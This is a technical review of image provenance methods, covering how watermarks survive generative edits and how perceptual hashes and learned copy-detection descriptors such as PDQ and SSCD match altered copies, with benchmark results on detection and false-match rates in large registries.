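A service that has the watermark's encoder can use a simpler method: read the payload before the edit and embed it again afterwards. In a comparison on older editors, Wu and colleagues found that this gave higher bit accuracy and changed the edits less than SafeMark did. However, the version they tested also writes meaningless bits onto pictures that had no watermark. SafeMark needs neither the encoder nor the decoder after training.

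Both methods require the editor's operator to cooperate, so neither helps when someone runs an unmodified editor at home. A cooperative operator could also sign a new provenance record that lists the photograph as a parent, and the preserved watermark would then help only if someone stripped that record.

### Replacing one region, with or without redrawing the rest

When a model replaces the boat in the flood photograph, the software can either paste the new object into the original photograph, which leaves the background pixels unchanged, or return the model's complete output, in which the autoencoder has rebuilt the background too. The two results may look the same to the user.

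To separate the effect of replacing part of a picture from the effect of rebuilding its background, Wang and colleagues made 900 edits to 300 pictures with Stable Diffusion 2. They saved each edit twice, once as the model's full output and once with the original background pasted back. The replaced regions covered between 3% and 35% of the picture. The errors came from the rebuilt background rather than the replaced region. EditGuard's decoder read every bit correctly when the original background was pasted back, but only about 54% of bits in the full output. Watermark Anything's accuracy fell from 100% to between 90% and 99%, depending on the source of the pictures, and it found no message in some of them.

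A decoder that tries to locate the edit may also confuse regions the user replaced with regions the autoencoder only rebuilt, because both can weaken the watermark. EditGuard marked essentially the whole background as edited when it received the full output.

ReliaGuard uses separate signals to carry an identifier and to locate edits. It embeds a 16-bit identifier with a version of VINE, after an error-correcting code expands the identifier to 96 bits. It then adds a second signal across the whole image, adjusting it in 200 small steps for each image until it is readable both in the marked image and in an autoencoder's reconstruction of it. A separate network uses this signal and the visible content to map the edit.

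After full-output edits, about 9% of the 96 coded bits were wrong, but error correction recovered every bit of the identifiers. Wang and colleagues scored each map by dividing its overlap with the true edit by the total area the two cover. ReliaGuard scored 86% on full outputs and 95% on pasted ones. The best competing method scored 41% on full outputs at the same false-alarm target. ReliaGuard's score on full outputs fell to 76% for the smallest edits.

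Ordinary processing after the edit damaged the identifier more than the edit itself did. After compression, resizing, rotation and similar changes, the decoder accepted the correct identifier in about 85% of cases with either kind of background.

ReliaGuard achieves these results at lower image quality, with an average PSNR of 32.7 dB, well short of the usual 40 dB. Its 16-bit identifier is also too short for a large registry. For a newspaper, the more interesting part of the design is its map, which could show readers that the car was added to a real photo of the flooded street.

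### Watermarks that a generator builds in

Some methods add a watermark while a model generates the picture. Stable Signature retrains the last part of the generator, which turns the compressed representation into pixels, so that the generator's pictures carry a fixed signature. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading alter the random noise from which generation starts. Tree-Ring inserts a pattern of rings into the noise's frequencies, and Gaussian Shading uses payload bits to choose the noise values. Both methods' detectors run the diffusion process backwards to estimate the noise a picture came from.

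Marks in a generator's starting noise can survive changes to fine detail because that noise shapes the whole composition. They don't suit existing photographs, because a camera doesn't start from noise and generating from marked noise would produce a new picture.

*ONRW* and ZoDiac are partial exceptions. *ONRW* (Ding, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a photograph into the noise from which Stable Diffusion would recreate it, adjusts that noise until a decoder can read the message in the recreated picture, and then pastes the original background back. ZoDiac also fits marked noise to an existing picture. Both methods have the model redraw at least part of the photograph. *ONRW* would replace the people in the rescue boat with a diffusion model's rendering of them, which a news photographer could hardly accept.

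In *Latent Watermarks Under Generative Editing*, Lee and Cho (2026) tested eight watermarks of this family, including ZoDiac, against five editors. For each editor, they used 100 source captions with five kinds of edit, such as swapping an object or changing the style. They measured detection right after the edit and again after each of seven further distortions, applied separately. The ranges below cover the five editors at their main settings, with thresholds meant to allow 1% false positives.

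| Watermark | Detected after the edit | Detected after edit and distortion (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Tree-Ring | 63–80% | 36–47% |
| ZoDiac | 99–100% | 82–91% |
| PRC | 99–100% | 80–93% |
| HSTR | 100% | 93–97% |
| HSQR | 100% | 99–100% |
| Gaussian Shading, TAG-WM, T2SMark | 100% | about 100% |

Repeated edits widened the gap between designs. After five consecutive edits, detection of Tree-Ring had dropped from 98% to 6%, while five of the other designs were still at 100%. But for four of those five, the scores of marked and unmarked images had moved closer together, a decline that the detection rate does not show.

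Lee and Cho measured false positives on unedited, unmarked pictures. Editing might also change the false positive rate, so edited unmarked pictures are the fairer comparison. *Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (Yossef, Patashnik and Zamir, 2026) includes such pictures.

Their own watermark needs no access to the generator's internals. It requests several candidate pictures for a prompt, converts each one's content into a short code, and uses a secret key to select which candidate to release. The detector checks whether a picture's code is among the codes that the key makes more likely to be selected. All the candidates are ordinary outputs, so the watermark adds no visible change, but a single picture provides only weak evidence that it is present.

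The team then used Qwen-Image-Edit, an open editor, to replace the main subject, the scene or the action, with 60 pictures for each type of edit and the same instructions for marked and unmarked pictures. Each cell shows the share of marked pictures that passed, then the share of unmarked ones, at a threshold meant to allow 20% false positives on unedited pictures.

| What the edit replaced | Their method, strongest setting | Tree-Ring | Gaussian Shading |
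|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 23% / 17% | 50% / 32% | 38% / 23% |
| Scene | 22% / 17% | 40% / 28% | 25% / 18% |
| Action | 23% / 22% | 32% / 13% | 25% / 15% |

The paper's own method barely distinguished marked pictures from unmarked ones. Tree-Ring and Gaussian Shading still detected a watermark more often in marked pictures, by 7 to 18 percentage points, but with 60 pictures per row, 7 points is only four pictures. When an edit only tidied up the background, the strongest setting of the paper's method kept 95% of its detections.

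Gaussian Shading did poorly here but had a perfect score in the other benchmark. The most likely reason is the type of edit. Lee and Cho used editors that preserve much of the source image's structure, while Yossef and colleagues asked for changes to the main content. Neither group tested both sets of edits on the same images, so this is a guess.

The editing models in these studies are all ones that researchers can download and run. Commercial editing apps may use stronger models, or may paste the original background back where a research pipeline would not, so a publisher can't take watermark survival rates for those apps from these tables.

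### Should a mark survive when little of the original is left?

Yossef and colleagues argue that a watermark should survive changes to an image's pixels but not changes to its content. Otherwise, someone could use a generative model to turn a newspaper's photo of a flooded street into a picture of a riot, and the newspaper's watermark would remain. A browser that then displayed the newspaper's name beside the riot would make the fabrication more credible.

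VINE and SafeMark are meant to keep watermarks readable after editing, to protect artists and photographers whose work others may alter and publish without credit. Lu and colleagues included video in W-Bench partly to see whether a clip made from a copyrighted picture could still be traced to it.

For recovering provenance records, it seems more useful for a watermark to survive editing than to be lost, provided that software describes the result correctly. If the watermark in the fabricated riot picture leads a fact-checker to the newspaper's record, and the newspaper shows the original, the fabrication is exposed. Without the watermark, the fact-checker has to find the source in some other way. The danger is that software may treat a readable watermark as approval of the edited picture.

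That argument weakens as less of the photograph remains. SafeMark can keep the identifier in a photograph of a church readable after an editor has turned the church into a skyscraper. The record still correctly identifies an image the picture was made from, but it no longer describes anything a viewer can see. If the fingerprint in the record doesn't match the edited picture, software could label the record as belonging to a source image. How reliable this is depends on how edits affect fingerprints.

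## How do perceptual hashes and learned descriptors recognise an altered copy?

A perceptual hash is a fingerprint that a fixed algorithm computes using only a picture's broad pattern of light and dark, which most processing leaves unchanged. Engineers can also compute fingerprints with a neural network, which they train on altered copies until it gives copies of the same picture similar lists of numbers, called learned descriptors.

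### Computing a PDQ hash

PDQ is the perceptual hash that Facebook, now Meta, released in 2019. Facebook's *Open-Sourcing Photo- and Video-Matching Technology to Make the Internet Safer* (2019) credits an older hash, pHash, as its inspiration, although the company wrote PDQ from scratch. Hypha's *Similarity at scale* illustrates the steps:

1. The software shrinks the picture to at most 512 × 512 pixels.
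2. It replaces each pixel's three colour values with one brightness value (0.299 · red + 0.587 · green + 0.114 · blue).
3. It blurs the result and reduces it to a grid of 64 × 64 values.
4. It applies a discrete cosine transform, which measures how strongly the grid contains each of a set of wave patterns, and keeps the 256 coarsest patterns.
5. It finds the median of these 256 numbers and writes a 1 for each number above it and a 0 for each of the others.

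The blur in the third step stops fine textures, such as a brick wall, from turning into false coarse patterns when the picture shrinks. MTRNord's *pdq_hasher.go*, a Go version of the code, averages neighbouring values along the rows and columns, then repeats both passes so that nearer pixels count for more.

For a grid a of brightness values, the fourth step computes

B(u, v) = (1/32) · Σ a(x, y) · cos[πu(2x + 1)/128] · cos[πv(2y + 1)/128],

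summed over all 64 × 64 positions, with u and v each running from 1 to 16. At u = 1 the pattern goes from light to dark once across the picture. At u = 16 it makes eight full cycles.

The formula explains why PDQ tolerates changes in brightness and contrast. Brightening every pixel by the same amount doesn't change the coefficients, because each pattern contains as much light as dark. Raising the contrast multiplies all the coefficients and their median by the same factor, so each coefficient stays on the same side of the median. Both arguments fail only where pixels reach pure black or white.

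Because the threshold is the median, half of the 256 bits are normally 1. A bit can then change from 0 to 1 only if another changes from 1 to 0, so distances between hashes are even. In *PDQ & TMK + PDQF* (2019), Dalins, Wilson and Boudry tested the hash on 225,887 images from Australian police investigations. After a change of file format, 94.9% of the hashes stayed the same, 5.0% differed by two bits, and none differed by one.

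PDQ also returns a quality score, because the hash of a nearly blank picture is unreliable. Such a picture has coefficients close to zero, so noise determines which side of the median each one falls on.

### How close is close enough?

The distance between two hashes is the number of bits in which they differ. If the bits of unrelated pictures were independent coin flips, the distance would average 256 · ½ = 128, with a standard deviation of √(256 · ½ · ½) = 8. The documentation of a Go version on pkg.go.dev gives Meta's threshold as 31 bits or fewer, while Dalins and colleagues used 30. Distances are nearly always even, so the two thresholds nearly always give the same result.

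A threshold of 31 bits is 97 below the average distance, or 12 standard deviations. If each bit were a coin flip, the chance of two hashes falling within that threshold would be about 8 × 10⁻³⁸, so even a registry of ten million images should never return a false match.

*Hamming distributions of popular perceptual hashing techniques* (McKeown and Buchanan, 2023) compared each of about a million Flickr photographs with 50 others chosen at random. The average distance was 128 bits and the standard deviation 8.2, almost exactly as the coin-flip model predicts. But the closest pair was only 10 bits apart, whereas 50 million coin-flip comparisons would be unlikely to produce a pair much closer than 84. Only files with identical bytes had been removed, so re-saved copies and near-identical shots may have remained. A registry's false matches therefore come mainly from pictures that really do look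 alike, and the binomial formula can't predict how many such pictures the registry holds.

At a similar tolerance, shorter hashes are more likely to match by chance. pHash works on a smaller grid of 32 × 32 values and keeps 64 bits. If it tolerates 7 differing bits, a slightly smaller share than PDQ's 31 of 256, two random hashes will match about four times in a hundred billion. In a registry of ten million images, that would produce one chance match in every few thousand lookups.

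### Why JPEG barely moves the hash and a crop destroys it

McKeown and Buchanan also altered 250,000 of the photographs and compared each copy's hash with the original's.

| Change to the picture | Average distance under PDQ (bits of 256) |
|---|---|
| JPEG at quality 30 | 2 |
| Crop of 5% from every edge | 83 |
| Black border of 30 pixels | 101 |
| Mirroring | 127 |
| A different picture | 128 |

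JPEG compression at quality 30 visibly degrades a picture, but McKeown and Buchanan found that it changed only about two bits of the PDQ hash. In a picture 1,024 pixels wide, the finest PDQ pattern takes 64 pixels, or eight JPEG blocks, to go from light to dark. PDQ therefore needs only the average brightness of each block. JPEG mostly discards detail inside a block, which PDQ's own blur would have removed anyway. At quality 30, the standard JPEG table rounds the average brightness to steps of about 3.4 levels out of 255, so the error is at most 1.7 levels, upwards in some blocks and downwards in others. Only coefficients already very near the median cross it and flip their bits.

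A crop changes far fewer pixel values but moves everything that remains. When someone trims 5% from each edge, the software stretches the rest over the full 64 × 64 grid. At the left edge, the finest pattern then starts 0.8 of the way from light to dark, so it is almost inverted there, although it still lines up in the middle. The coarsest pattern starts only 0.05 of the way. The coarse bits therefore tend to stay the same while the fine ones become random, which is consistent with a distance of 83 rather than 128. Dalins and colleagues found that crops smaller than this also exceeded the threshold, and that after a crop of about 20% the hash was close to random.

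Rotation does similar damage. Rotating a picture by 5 degrees moves the middle of each side by about 4% of the picture's width, nearly as far as the 5% crop moves the edges. Rotation also mixes horizontal patterns with vertical ones.

An opaque logo in one corner can also prevent PDQ from matching a copy, because every coefficient depends on the whole grid. When Dalins and colleagues added a logo a quarter as wide as the picture's shorter side, just over half the copies fell outside the threshold. Lines of text had much less effect.

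Mirroring a picture reverses the sign of every coefficient with an odd u and leaves the others unchanged. The median is usually near zero, so about half the bits flip, and the mirrored copy's hash looks like that of an unrelated picture. But software can derive the mirrored hash without processing the picture again, by negating alternate columns of the transform, as Code Maven describes. The same approach works for quarter turns, giving eight variants in all. A registry can compare all eight with its entries, though this takes eight times as many comparisons. Dalins and colleagues reported that the closest variant was typically about 57 bits away even for cropped pictures. The algorithm doesn't obviously explain this result, because none of the variants undoes a crop. Accepting matches at that distance would also mean almost doubling the threshold.

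The border in the table does so much damage because it shrinks the picture within the frame. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, the Image-Code of the International Standard Content Code (ISCC, ISO 24138) trims uniform borders before it reduces the picture to 32 × 32 grey values and takes the cosine transform. It keeps 64 bits by default, or 256 in a longer version. Trimming restores the flood photograph if a website has put it on a black background, but not if it sits among buttons and comments in a screenshot, because they don't form a uniform border. Trimming doesn't reverse a crop either.

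### Training a network on artificial copies

A perceptual hash computed by a fixed procedure tolerates only alterations that happen to have little effect on the calculation. Engineers can choose which alterations a learned descriptor should tolerate by including them in its training, as the noise layer does for a watermark.

The standard example is SSCD, a model from Meta. In *A Self-Supervised Descriptor for Image Copy Detection*, Pizzi, Roy and colleagues (2022) count two images as copies only if they come from the same two-dimensional source. Two photographers standing side by side who photograph the same flooded street therefore produce two originals, however similar the pictures look.

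Training needs no collection of real copies, because the software makes its own altered copies. In each step, it takes 4,096 pictures and makes two altered versions of each. The alterations include crops, mirroring, colour changes and strong blur, and sometimes rotation, JPEG compression, and added text or emoji. In a few cases, the software blends two pictures or pastes part of one into another, and the result counts as a copy of both. A neural network turns each version into a descriptor z of 512 numbers, scaled to length 1. The similarity of two descriptors is their dot product, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles.

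The contrastive loss, called InfoNCE, treats every version as a multiple-choice question: which of the other 8,191 comes from the same picture? For version i and its partner j, the loss is

ℓ(i, j) = −log [exp(z_i · z_j / τ) / Σ exp(z_i · z_k / τ)],

where the sum covers every version k except i itself. The temperature τ is 0.05, which turns small differences in similarity into large differences in the loss.

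Suppose the partner has a similarity of 0.8 and the other 8,190 versions have 0.1 each. The partner gets 99.3% of the total, and the loss is 0.007. If one of the others is a lookalike with a similarity of 0.7, the partner's share drops to 88% and the loss rises about twentyfold. The network therefore learns most from pictures that are easy to confuse, and large batches help because they contain more such pictures.

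Another change concerns how the network condenses its findings. Its last layer reports, for each of many visual features, how strongly the feature appears at each position in the picture. Classifiers usually average over the positions. SSCD uses a generalised mean,

g = (average of xᵖ)^(1/p), with p = 3,

which gives strong responses more weight. If a feature scores 4 at one position and 0 at three others, the plain average is 1 and the generalised mean is 2.5. That should help when the copied content fills only part of the frame.

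### Why the descriptors have to spread out

A registry applies one distance threshold to every lookup. This can cause false matches if descriptors crowd together in some regions, because a distance that reliably indicates a copy among rare subjects may be common between unrelated beach photographs. Pizzi and colleagues also found that ordinary contrastive training produced 512-dimensional descriptors that varied in only about 256 dimensions.

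They therefore added an entropy term known as KoLeo:

L_KoLeo = −(1/N) · Σ log (min ‖z_i − z_j‖).

For each image, the KoLeo term takes the logarithm of the distance to the nearest descriptor from a different picture. Because of the logarithm, it pushes a pair at distance 0.1 apart ten times as strongly as a pair at distance 1, so it mainly separates close neighbours. The total loss is InfoNCE + λ · KoLeo.

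In one set of experiments, setting the weight λ to 30 raised recall@1 from 58.6% to 69.8%. Above 40, training became unstable and tended to spread the descriptors evenly without keeping copies together. A weight of 30 is far higher than in earlier work on image search, where values above 1 had reduced accuracy. Copy detection needs unusually wide separation because the descriptors of two different pictures should be far apart even when they show the same kind of thing.

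SSCD is largely insensitive to text, so it can't tell apart pictures that consist entirely of writing. It may also match two different photographs of one landmark, and it often misses a picture that fills a small part of a collage. *MONET* (2026), a dataset for training image generators, removed duplicates with pHash, then another 5.22 million images with SSCD. SSCD caught mirrored and heavily cropped copies that pHash misses, but it also wrongly grouped some pictures made from a common template. A newspaper's registry might have the same problem with weather maps or election graphics.

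### The 2021 challenge and newer models

SSCD and most competing models report results on DISC21, the dataset from Meta's 2021 Image Similarity Challenge. The main test has one million reference images and 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are copies of a reference, some edited automatically and others manually. The other queries have no source in the collection, so a model has to determine whether there is any match, as a registry must.

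The usual score is micro-average precision (µAP), which measures how well true copies rank above false matches when the candidates from all queries are sorted by similarity in one list. A model scores poorly if the right similarity threshold differs from query to query, even when it ranks each query's own candidates well.

The challenge had one track for descriptors and another for models that examine two pictures together. According to Kazempourradi and colleagues, the winning descriptor used a large memory bank and negative-embedding subtraction. The memory bank stores descriptors from earlier training steps, so each picture can be compared with far more non-matching pictures than one batch can hold. The subtraction removes part of what a finished descriptor has in common with those of pictures known not to match.

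Pizzi and colleagues use a related correction. They measure a query's average similarity to a background set of unrelated images and subtract a multiple of that average from all the query's scores. A picture that resembles many others, such as a plain blue sky, then needs a closer match to pass. This raised SSCD's µAP from 61.5% to 72.5%. The correction complicates the registry and may hide true matches for pictures that look like the background set.

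These scores may overstate how well a model recognises altered copies in general if it was trained on alterations like those in the test. SSCD's designers based their added text and emoji partly on DISC21, although they also got strong results with only blur and the standard alterations.

The contrastive loss trains a network to recognise that two pictures match, but not which parts match. The software that alters the training pictures can track where every pixel went, but earlier training didn't use this information. *Tracing Copied Pixels and Regularizing Patch Affinity in Copy Detection* (Lu, Nie and colleagues, 2026) keeps a table of pixel coordinates and updates it with every crop, rotation or paste. Its CopyNCE loss then trains the network to link each small patch of the copy to the patches it came from.

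Suppose a patch takes 12%, 20%, 20% and 48% of its area from four patches of the original. For descriptors, the team raises these shares to the third power and rescales them, which gives targets of about 1%, 6%, 6% and 86%. The loss penalises the network if its patch similarities differ from the targets.

Without score correction, CopyNCE reached a µAP of 70.5%, compared with 61.5% for SSCD. With correction, the scores were nearly equal (72.6% and 72.5%), though CopyNCE still found more copies at 90% precision. The patch loss added only 1.6 points to the CopyNCE descriptor's score, while a separate step that searches the whole training set for confusing pictures added about 11. In the version that compares two pictures directly, the patch loss added 12.6 points, which makes sense because that version can also use the patches at lookup. This version is too slow to run against a whole registry,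 so it is better suited to checking a shortlist.

To reduce computation, *Relational Self-supervised Distillation with Compact Descriptors for Image Copy Detection* (2024) trains a small network to reproduce the similarities that a larger one finds between images. It also penalises the small network for mistaking lookalikes for copies.

### Descriptors that capture meaning

DINOv2 and CLIP are general-purpose networks that many developers use for image search. CLIP learned from pictures with captions and gives a picture and its caption similar vectors. One caption could describe both photographers' pictures of the flooded street, so CLIP's training does little to separate them. DINOv2 learned from images without captions, but it is meant to supply features for tasks such as classification, where pictures of the same kind of object should have similar vectors.

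In experiments by Pizzi and colleagues, increasing the weight of the entropy term improved copy detection but reduced accuracy at classifying images, which suggests that the two aims conflict. DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2, reached a µAP of 32.2% on DISC21, about half of SSCD's score.

Even so, a provenance service might choose DINOv2. Kazempourradi and colleagues note that capturing what an image means helps when a copy has undergone heavy geometric change, since a rotated photograph of a flooded street still shows a flooded street. However, such a descriptor may return a different photograph of the same object. DINOv2's licence also permits commercial use, whereas SSCD and the challenge winner were trained on DISC21, which its publishers released for non-commercial purposes only.

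### Should an edited picture match at all?

Designers disagree about whether the flood photograph's fingerprint should still lead to the newspaper's record after someone paints a car over the rescue boat. *ARIA* (Li, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2022) contrasts two systems, SImProv and OSCAR-Net. Tu Bui and John Collomosse worked on both, so the disagreement isn't between rival groups.

Black, Bui and colleagues (2023) trained SImProv to match an edited picture to its original, using originals and versions that people had made from them in Photoshop, along with ordinary changes in quality and shape. OSCAR-Net, which describes a picture through the objects in it, is meant to match compressed or resized copies but not edited ones. Both use contrastive training, but manipulated versions count as matches when training SImProv and as non-matches when training OSCAR-Net.

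As with watermarks, the argument for refusing to match an altered picture is that a genuine record shouldn't lend it credibility. A system that refuses is also simpler. SImProv, which does match altered pictures, needs another network to compare the query with the original and show where they differ, and a viewer who sees only the match could be misled.

But when OSCAR-Net rejects a picture as manipulated, the viewer gets the same result as for a picture that nobody registered, so a forger only has to make an edit large enough to break the link. The network must also use the pixels to distinguish edits that alter the story from those that don't. This is difficult because the same operation, cropping, can tidy the edge of the frame or remove a person. For fingerprints too, it therefore seems more useful to match an altered copy than to refuse it, provided that the software warns that the copy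 may differ from the original.

Most fingerprints outside this debate match an image to a slightly edited copy by default. PDQ encodes only coarse patterns, so swapping a car in a photo may flip a few bits and leave the hash well within the matching threshold. SSCD is trained to treat a picture with an emoji pasted over it as a copy of the original.

### Searching a large registry

Fingerprints differ greatly in size. The stored bits below come from Kazempourradi and colleagues, and the last column follows from them.

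| Fingerprint | Pictures it places close together | Bits per image | Ten million images |
|---|---|---|---|
| pHash, ISCC Image-Code (default) | Same coarse pattern of light and dark | 64 | 0.08 GB |
| PDQ | Same coarse pattern of light and dark | 256 | 0.32 GB |
| 2021 challenge winner | Copies of one picture | 8,192 | 10 GB |
| SSCD (standard version) | Copies of one picture | 16,384 | 20 GB |
| DINOv2 (small version) | Similar content | 12,288 | 15 GB |
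| CLIP (open version) | Similar content | 16,384 | 20 GB |

With short binary hashes, a registry can find every match within a set distance without comparing the query with every hash. It splits PDQ's 256 bits into 16 pieces of 16 bits. If two hashes differ in at most 31 bits, at least one piece must differ in no more than one bit, because two differences in every piece would make 32. The registry keeps a table for each piece, which lists the images under each of its 65,536 possible values. For a query, it looks up every piece unchanged and with each single bit flipped, which takes 16 · 17 = 272 lookups. With ten million evenly distributed hashes, this leaves about 41,500 candidates to compare in full, or 0.4% of the registry. Real hashes are less evenly distributed, so some lookups will return more.

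Long vectors have no such guarantee, and large services use approximate nearest-neighbour search, which gives up a little accuracy for speed. Black and colleagues describe a typical arrangement for 100 million images. Each descriptor has 256 numbers, and storing all the descriptors at full precision would take 102 GB. The software first sorts the descriptors into 1,024 clusters, then compares a query only with those in the clusters whose centres are nearest to it. Searching ten clusters skips about 99% of the registry.

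Product quantisation then compresses each vector to 128 bits. One way to reach that size is to cut the 256 numbers into 16 pieces and to learn 256 typical examples of each piece. The registry stores only which example is closest, and that takes one byte per piece. The distance from a query q to a stored vector x is then approximately

d²(q, x) ≈ Σ ‖q_m − c_m(x)‖², summed over the 16 pieces m,

where c_m(x) is the stored example. The software works out the 16 · 256 = 4,096 possible terms once per query. After that, each stored image costs 16 table lookups and some additions. The 102 GB shrink to 1.6 GB.

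Vectors can also be converted to binary hashes. Kazempourradi and colleagues multiplied DINOv2's 384-number vector by a secret random matrix and kept only the signs of the 256 results. Each sign depends on which side of a random plane the vector lies, so the chance that two vectors differ in a bit is the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. At a similarity of 0.9, the angle is 26 degrees and about 37 of the 256 bits differ. Unrelated vectors at right angles differ in about 128 bits, as do PDQ hashes of unrelated images.

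Both shortcuts for searching vectors can miss the original. It may be in a nearby cluster that the search skips, or compression may make a lookalike seem closer to the query. SImProv therefore treats the first 100 results as a shortlist. A slower network compares the query with each candidate, and another selects the best match or rejects them all. On a single graphics card, searching the registry took 40 milliseconds and checking the shortlist took 400. Kazempourradi and colleagues compared every query with every image in their registry at full precision, so their retrieval rates don't account for the matches an approximate search would miss.

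## How often does retrieval find the right original, and how often the wrong one?

A fingerprint's recovery rate means little without its false-match rate at the same threshold, because loosening the threshold raises both. Kazempourradi and colleagues measured both rates for 21 image fingerprints.

### A registry of product photographs

Their registry held 98,985 product photographs from Amazon listings, of which 5,000 were originals and 93,985 were distractors that no lookup should return. The team altered 2,000 of the originals in 35 ways, from JPEG compression to pasting the picture onto another photograph. They looked up every altered copy and the 2,000 unaltered files, for a total of 72,000 lookups. They also made the same changes to 1,514 photographs that were not in the registry, to measure how often a lookup returns a match for an unregistered image.

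The team used half of the unregistered photographs to set each method's threshold and the other half to check it. The first half produced 27,684 lookups, each comparing a picture with every entry in the registry, for a total of 2.74 billion comparisons. The main threshold allows one false match per ten million comparisons, or about 274 in total. A registered image counts as detected only if its true original ranks first and passes the threshold.

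| Fingerprint | Recall@1 | Detected at the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 91.9% | 75.5% |
| SSCD (standard version) | 92.9% | 71.2% |
| DINOv2-B (base version) | 87.2% | 65.0% |
| DINOv2-S (small version) | 87.7% | 61.2% |
| PDQ, all eight mirrored and turned variants | 62.3% | 54.6% |
| DINOv2-S, reduced to 256 bits with a secret key | 83.2% | 51.9% |
| PDQ | 57.9% | 49.5% |
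| ISCC Image-Code (64 bits) | 55.8% | 42.7% |
| pHash (64 bits) | 56.3% | 37.3% |
| CLIP (open version) | 86.4% | 35.6% |

CLIP ranks the true original first almost as often as DINOv2 does, but more than half of those matches fail the threshold. CLIP places many different products close together, so the threshold must be very strict to separate them. Far fewer of PDQ's matches fail. Choosing a fingerprint by recall@1 would therefore favor CLIP over PDQ, even though PDQ detects more copies once a threshold is applied.

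Because of the licence on the top two methods' training data, DINOv2-B leads among those that a company could deploy.

### Which copies each method misses

All the methods still find almost every original after compression, rescaling and changes of colour or brightness. They differ on changes that move the picture's content. After a centred crop that keeps 70% of each side, recall@1 is 0% for PDQ, 12% for ISCC, 91% for DINOv2-S and 98% for SSCD. PDQ's recall@1 also falls to 0% after a 15-degree rotation. Comparing all eight variants of a PDQ hash matches copies that were mirrored or rotated by quarter turns, which accounts for PDQ's five-point gain in the table.

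The ISCC code is the only hash in the test that survives padding. It trims uniform borders, so it finds every padded copy. But it finds only 52% of copies with added noise, while PDQ finds all of them.

Nearly every method fails on screenshots and overlays. When the software pasted a photograph at half size onto another photograph, the best method (the 2021 winner) ranked the original first in 58% of cases. For photographs inside a screenshot of an app, the best result was 18%. The best methods with a commercial licence reached 21% and 4%, and the hashes found none. A single descriptor summarises the whole frame, most of which now shows something else. The chat group in the flood example should therefore crop its screenshot to the photograph before looking it up, as it would for a watermark.

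PDQ's 49.5% in the table is an average over 35 changes, about a third of which are crops, rotations and similar shifts. PDQ finds nearly every copy of some kinds and no copies of others, so its success rate depends on how the images have been changed. A newspaper using PDQ would do much better than 49.5% if its photographs mostly circulate as smaller, recompressed files, and worse if readers mostly crop them.

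Two of the older hashes can fail even on an unaltered file. The team fingerprinted the same 200 files on a cloud server and on an Apple laptop, whose processors round some calculations differently. With Marr–Hildreth, one of the two hashes, the fingerprints of 23 files from one machine did not match those from the other. PDQ, pHash and ISCC gave identical codes on both machines.

### What happens when the registry grows

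Looking up an unregistered image in a registry of N entries produces N · p false matches on average, where p is the false-match rate for a single pair of images (see the first section). The table gives this average for larger registries and stricter thresholds.

| Entries in the registry | p = 1 in 10 million | p = 1 in 100 million | p = 1 in a billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 98,985 | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.0001 |
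| 10 million | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 100 million | 10 | 1 | 0.1 |

A registry of ten million images would need a rate of one false match per billion image pairs to have as few false matches per lookup as the benchmark's registry. The benchmark can't show how many copies a method would still detect at that rate, because its calibration lookups would allow only two or three false matches, and the team reports a threshold only if the data allow at least five.

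The strictest false-match rate it could test was one in a hundred million. Moving from the main threshold to this rate reduced detection from 71.2% to 69.7% for SSCD and from 61.2% to 57.1% for DINOv2-S. If another tenfold tightening lowered DINOv2-S detection by about the same amount, it would detect around 53% of copies in a registry of ten million, but that is a guess. The 64-bit versions of pHash and ISCC can't reach even the one-in-a-hundred-million rate, because different products share identical codes so often that requiring an exact match still produces too many false matches.

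N · p is the average number of false matches per lookup, not the probability that a lookup returns a wrong record. One unregistered picture may match a dozen entries while a hundred others match none. With an average of one false match per lookup, about 63% of lookups would return a wrong record if the matches were independent, and fewer if they cluster on certain pictures. In the held-out half of the benchmark, PDQ returned a wrong record in 267 of 26,820 lookups (1.0%), as the calculation predicts. DINOv2-S did so in only 180 (0.7%), perhaps because its false matches were more clustered.

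Whether 0.7% is acceptable depends on what share of the images people look up are registered. Suppose a browser makes 10,000 lookups and only 100 are for registered images. At the measured rates, DINOv2-S would find the right record for about 61 of them. It would also return about 66 wrong records for the other 9,900 images, so more than half of its answers would be wrong. If 5,000 of the lookups were for registered images, it would return about 3,060 right answers and 34 wrong ones.

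The first case is closer to what large platforms report. *The 2021 Image Similarity Dataset and Challenge* (Douze, Tolias and colleagues, 2021) describes the copy detection that Facebook runs on uploads, most of which have no match in the database. It also gives an example, using the challenge's numbers, in which a method searches one million reference images for 50,000 queries, of which 10,000 are true copies. The method finds 6,000 of the copies and makes 1,500 false matches, so 80% of its answers are right. With ten million references and the same threshold, it still finds 6,000 copies but makes 15,000 false matches, so only 29% of its answers are right. The paper gives this as the reason large systems act only on very confident matches and accept missing many copies.

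The browser example is probably too pessimistic in one respect. The benchmark's unregistered images were product photographs from the same marketplace as the registry, often on the same white background. A random picture from the web would resemble a registered product less closely. The value of p also depends on the registry's contents, not just on the fingerprint. Adding landscapes to a product registry lowers p, and adding more versions of products already in the registry raises it.

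### Near-copies in the catalogue

Versions of the same product cause more false matches in this benchmark than any weakness in the fingerprints. A marketplace sells one design printed on cases for different phones, or one ring with different stones, and reuses the photograph with small changes. If each version has its own record, matching one version to another counts as an error, even though a viewer might struggle to tell the pictures apart.

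Kazempourradi and colleagues therefore cleaned the data before the main test. They treated two pictures as the same asset if any one of PDQ, SSCD or DINOv2-B placed them very close together. This removed 6% of the distractors and 24% of the photographs that were supposed to be unregistered. They then repeated the evaluation twice, once with a narrower rule that required two of the three methods to agree and once with no cleaning. The table shows detection at the main threshold.

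| Fingerprint | Any one method flags the pair | Two of three agree | No cleaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 challenge winner | 75.5% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| SSCD | 71.2% | 51.2% | 21.7% |
| DINOv2-B | 65.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| DINOv2-S | 61.2% | 54.4% | 19.2% |
| PDQ | 49.5% | 47.1% | 21.4% |
| ISCC (256 bits) | 45.8% | 44.8% | 0% |

Without cleaning, detection rates fall sharply for every method. None exceeds 24%, even at a slightly looser threshold that lets through 1% of lookups for unregistered images. Recall@1 hardly changes, so the fingerprints still rank the originals about as well as before. Detection falls because the threshold must now be strict enough to separate a registered design from its near-copies, and it therefore also rejects most altered copies of the design itself.

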